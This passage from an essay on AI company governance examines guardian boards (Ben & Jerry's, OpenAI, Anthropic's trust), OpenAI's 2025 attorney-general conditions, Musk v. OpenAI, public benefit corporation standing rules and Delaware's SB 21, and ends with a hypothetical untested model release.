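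Their main case is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board of 11. Unilever had two seats, and nine independent directors elected their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand.

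For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private. In May 2021, the board decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity, and in July Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected. The licensee could not just stop selling in the settlements, because Israeli law does not let a company refuse to sell in some places under Israeli control while selling in others.

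At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Customers organized boycotts, and several lawsuits followed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a short period, by Fried and Reiter's estimate, and its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement the next year. The board was probably not responsible for all of this. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the boycott announcement, and when Jope's departure became public, Reuters linked it to a failed attempt to buy a business from the drugmaker GSK.

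The boycott also harmed the directors' own mission. In June 2022, Unilever settled with the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Before the boycott, he had only a license that could expire. Fried and Reiter call this harm to both investors and the mission "double trouble," and the risk of it "Ben & Jerry's risk."

In a settlement with Unilever, later amended, the directors won a promise of $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years, and $5 million for human rights groups, though the two sides were soon back in court over the payments. Fried and Reiter count these payments as a further cost to investors. They also argue that the boycott fell outside the mission the directors were supposed to guard, which had concerned things like sustainable farming and philanthropy. If so, part of the trouble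 came from directors who stretched a loosely worded mandate, and a board that stopped an unsafe AI model would be acting much closer to the core of its mandate.

The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

### Counting to three

Fried and Reiter say OpenAI's directors also endangered both investors and safety. By firing Altman, they nearly wiped out the investors. Afterwards, most of the directors lost their seats, and Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caring about safety left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe." That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how safe OpenAI would be if the board had kept Altman, and some of those researchers might have left anyway.

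Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission-driven bodies but have no comparable outside investors. They also leave out Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies want much the same things as investors. The choice of comparison matters because research cited in *Amoral Drift* finds that the wider group of foundation-owned companies has been fairly successful commercially. However, those companies had fewer severe conflicts to survive, and Fried and Reiter want to study such conflicts.

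Three cases can show that guardians are capable of doing serious damage, and roughly how it happens, but not how often. Two of the three were failures, but law reviews are much less likely to cover guardians who get their way quietly. Ben & Jerry's went 20 years without an open fight, and its board says that in 2008 it even persuaded Unilever to keep open a Vermont factory that mattered to the local economy.

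The record also doesn't show that Ben & Jerry's independent directors were impossible to remove. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit on those directors. The limit forced out the chair and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the term limit. Fried and Reiter point out that everyone had treated the board as irremovable through four years of conflict.

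Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Most of what they measure at Ben & Jerry's is harm to Unilever's shareholders. They also argue that guardians at one or two AI companies may do little for the public if competitors without guardians take up whatever those companies turn down.

### Who should be able to overrule the trust

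Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to work mainly as a threat. Fried told Gioino that guardians would probably retreat from any plan that investors strongly opposed.

Like Fried and Reiter, the critics who call the trust powerless expect the threat of an override to restrain trustees. They worry that stockholders may never have to use it, because trustees who fear it will avoid doing anything stockholders dislike. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they accept this because their first concern is the danger to investors. The critics want a trust that can impose losses on investors when safety requires it.

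John Morley, a Yale law professor, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, had defended the override on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, before the critics wrote. They were Anthropic's outside counsel and had helped design and draft the trust. They argued that the override protected stockholders from the trustees in an untested arrangement, and tied the rising supermajority to the growing power of the technology. This is a sensible reason to have an override, but it does not address the critics' complaint that the thresholds are unpublished.

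All of them wrote before the S-1. Fried and Reiter assumed that investors could take away the trustees' powers. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees now control that decision instead, so investors have less protection than Fried and Reiter thought in May 2026, and trustees who want to keep their powers have more reason to worry about the founders than about investors.

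## What the law lets outsiders enforce

Someone who wants to sue an AI company for betraying its mission first needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Charity law gives standing mainly to state officials, and company law gives it to shareholders. Neither gives it to people just because a dangerous model might hurt them.

### Charity law and the attorneys general

A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, and they owe it duties of care and loyalty. A charity has no shareholders to enforce these duties, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, who can ask a court to block a deal, recover misused assets or remove directors. OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit that exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in this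 case means "all of humanity," as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, even when that purpose is to benefit humanity. Courts limit standing partly to protect charities from harassment by people who dislike their decisions, so enforcement depends on officials paying attention. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warned that OpenAI's businesses might put profit above the nonprofit's purpose, and thought it "imperative that some government authority remain alert."

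The Internal Revenue Service can also act against a charity that breaks the conditions of its tax exemption. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Aprill explains why the foundation still counts as a public charity. A private foundation would face stricter federal rules, including a general 20% cap on the voting stock that it and its insiders may hold in a business.

### The conditions of October 2025

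OpenAI originally proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, pressed it to change the plan. Jennings's review took more than a year, and her office hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. In October 2025, both agreed not to object to a revised plan. The main conditions appear in her announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI:

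- On safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that can vote for directors. This lasts as long as the foundation holds its special Class N stock.
- The chair of the foundation's safety committee can attend all of the commercial board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. At least one foundation director besides the chair must stay off that board.
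- California's attorney general gets quarterly meetings with senior company staff. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

These terms address part of an objection from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. It had warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would have to put the mission first only if the charter required it. OpenAI's charter now requires this for decisions about safety and security, but not for other decisions.

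California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement alone. But the attorney general gets only 21 days' warning of a proposed change, without the power to veto it, and would still have to challenge it under charity law. The memorandum also lets the foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N stock, on which most of their power depends. Neither state defined how much risk is too much, so the foundation's safety committee has to judge that for itself.

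Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, but he returned within days, so the episode does little to refute Weissman. Before the restructuring, Chan Loui told the podcast host Wiblin that the nonprofit's part-time directors might be able to defend its interests with a "heroic effort" and some help from the attorneys general. They got that help in 2025, while OpenAI needed the states' cooperation, but they may find it harder to get in a dispute over an ordinary product release.

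### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors can sometimes sue as well. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and in August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that its leaders had broken both conditions. He also claimed they had unjustly enriched themselves and Microsoft had helped. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

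Whether a donor could bring such a case was unclear. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, disagreed about a donor's standing to sue. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026, she relied on a 1964 California decision that let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005, another California court had let a donor sue a university for failing to meet the terms of a gift for a professorship.

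Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue as the person who had created the alleged trust. A trial would decide whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. Most donors could not sue on this basis, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust.

In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory and that the judge accepted it. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years, so the claims failed if Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. Evidence in the January order helps explain the verdict. Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and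 in September 2020 Musk publicly wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft."

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust." Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would depend on a narrow legal question, perhaps about when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

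Gradual change makes it hard for anyone trying to enforce a mission to know when to sue. OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, took larger investments from Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and adopted a public benefit corporation structure in 2025. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to point to, but waiting for clear proof may mean missing the filing deadline.

Tallarita used Musk's earlier suit, filed in 2024 over an alleged "founding agreement," to argue that a social purpose is very hard to make binding. The agreement supposedly committed OpenAI to develop its technology for the public benefit "when applicable," and the board would decide when that was. A better contract could forbid particular transactions, such as licensing technology to a for-profit company. But the board has to keep control of decisions such as when to fire a chief executive, and it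 can use that discretion to abandon the mission as well as to protect it.

Tallarita thought nonprofit directors' duties were typically enforceable only by attorneys general, who are too busy and understaffed to police many charities. He proposed that AI companies give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it. Musk had a strong incentive to sue OpenAI, partly because he owned a competing AI company, but that also made him a poor representative of the public. OpenAI argued in its defense that he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, but the jury did not need to decide that issue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

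### Public benefit corporation law

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires their directors to balance shareholder returns, the company's stated public benefit, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce this duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the top of the range that the University of Western Australia gives for OpenAI's planned listing, a 2% stake would be worth $20 billion, far more than the $2 million needed once the company is listed.

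No one else has a claim, because under the same statute directors owe no duty to people solely for having an interest in the public benefit. A shareholder sues as a part-owner of a company that its directors have mismanaged. This protects a PBC from lawsuits by everyone its products affect, but leaves enforcement to shareholders, who usually profit when the company puts money first.

If Anthropic's founders give most of their shares to charities, some of those charities could easily meet the $2 million threshold to sue directors. Many employees could too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not, since it owns one share with no economic value, so it would have to replace directors instead of suing them.

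A shareholder with standing would still find it hard to win. A board satisfies the duty if its decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors who record a serious discussion of the risks and then choose profit will usually meet this standard. A court could order a board to reconsider or stop a plan, but damages are less likely because company charters commonly protect directors from paying for honest mistakes. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter, since its directors cannot defend an unsafe release by citing financial returns.

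### Delaware's law on controllers

Controllers owe duties to other shareholders when they use their power for their own benefit. If a founder sells a private company he owns to a public company he controls, the other shareholders can sue, and a court can cancel the deal or make him pay compensation. Under the older Delaware rules, the controller had to prove that the price and the process were fair unless both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved the deal.

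In March 2025, Delaware enacted SB 21, which lets most deals with a controlling shareholder qualify for legal protection with approval from either independent directors or disinterested shareholders. Freeze-outs, in which a controller forces out the remaining shareholders, still need both. The law also makes directors' independence harder to challenge and limits which internal records shareholders can inspect. Someone with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controller unless they have the power to elect most of the board.

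Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged the new law, SB 21, in a suit over the company's purchase of assets from its controller for $117 million, according to Mondaq. He argued that the law unconstitutionally took away judges' power to grant fair remedies and eliminated claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*, the court held that legislators may change the rules judges apply, even for past deals, and that Rutledge had no vested property right in the old rules.

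The ruling matters well beyond one energy company. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, report that Delaware companies make up 92% of the market value of American controlled companies. SpaceX is an exception, having moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. They expect SB 21 to help controllers obtain private benefits through six channels:

1. Controllers can have the company issue nonvoting shares and sell their own portion, which raises cash without reducing their votes. Meta attempted this in 2016, but litigation stopped it.
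2. They can remove sunset clauses. Bebchuk and Kastiel reviewed the charters that have such clauses and found that they commonly did not require public investors to approve a change.
3. They can award themselves enormous pay packages, following the example of Tesla and Musk.
4. They can buy a large part of the company, perhaps 40% of its revenues, without triggering the stricter rules for freeze-outs.
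5. They can steer contracts and business opportunities to other companies they own.
6. They can move the company to a state with laxer rules without the approval of disinterested shareholders.

Some of these channels look narrower at Anthropic. The founders don't need nonvoting shares to protect their fixed vote. A Delaware board must also approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, so directors chosen by the trust could refuse to remove the founders' sunset clause. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that at an ordinary controlled company, approval by two directors is enough under SB 21, and the controller can replace directors who refuse.

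Their 2017 condition also applies to actions that hurt the company. If such an action gives $100 million of private benefits to a controller who owns a fraction *α* of the equity, the controller gains as long as the company loses less than $100 million/*α*. At 10% ownership, that threshold is $1 billion.

Supporters of SB 21 reply that the old rules made honest deals expensive too. Fox Rothschild notes that judges found fairness claims difficult to dismiss early, which often led to costly litigation. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for Delaware, also cites fears that companies would leave the state. If they went somewhere with weaker rules, their shareholders might have less protection than under SB 21. *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Two* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026) reports that critics called SB 21 the "billionaire's bill" and that lawyers from firms representing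 Meta, Musk and Tesla attended meetings in Delaware the month before it passed.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's six channels are predictions, but investors reacted to the bill immediately. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, by Khoo and Tallarita, compares the share prices of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. The Delaware companies did 1.4% worse on average, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Dual-class companies fell 2.3% more than single-class ones. Investors had reacted little or not at all to an earlier court decision that reaffirmed the double approval rule.

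Those results support the critics, especially since the losses were larger where controllers had more power. But other news could also have moved prices in those few days. Many dual-class companies are in technology, so bad news for technology shares could look like an effect of the bill if the study did not adjust for it.

### A broken safety promise

Suppose a founder-controlled AI company has promised not to release a model until outside experts have tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch a similar model. The board releases the company's model untested at the founder's urging, and profits rise.

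If this is an ordinary company with no charitable parent, an attorney general can't bring a charity case against it, and PBC law does not apply. The law on controlling shareholders probably doesn't help either, because the founder profits only through shares, in the same proportion as other shareholders, so there is no conflicted deal. If the release later caused a disaster, shareholders might sue the directors for ignoring warnings, but the suit would be over the company's losses.

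If an AI company is a listed public benefit corporation, holders of $2 million of its stock could argue that the board failed to balance profit against the danger to the public of releasing a model. They might persuade a judge to stop the release if the directors had barely discussed the risk. But they would have to act fast, because a court cannot recall a model after people have downloaded copies.

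A charitable parent would make the biggest difference to what outsiders can enforce. An attorney general could sue the parent's directors for letting the business abandon the charity's purpose. At OpenAI, which no founder controls, the states could also rely on the conditions set in 2025. A donor could sue only if it had made a gift on terms that the release violated.

Suppose the founder also owns the company that buys early access to the model. Other shareholders could challenge that sale as a conflicted deal, though approval by two independent directors might defeat the challenge. Even if the shareholders won, the court would decide whether the company got a fair price, not whether the model was safe. Anyone the model injured might have an ordinary claim for damages, but only after the injury.

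In Fortune on the day of the Musk verdict, Stavros Gadinis proposed that courts review how AI companies make safety decisions, much as they review how a board sells a company. Under his "social business judgment standard," companies would have to consult experts, give reasons, assign responsibility to senior officers and report on their own compliance to an independent board committee. The board in this example would probably fail that test. Gadinis did not specify who would have standing to bring the case.
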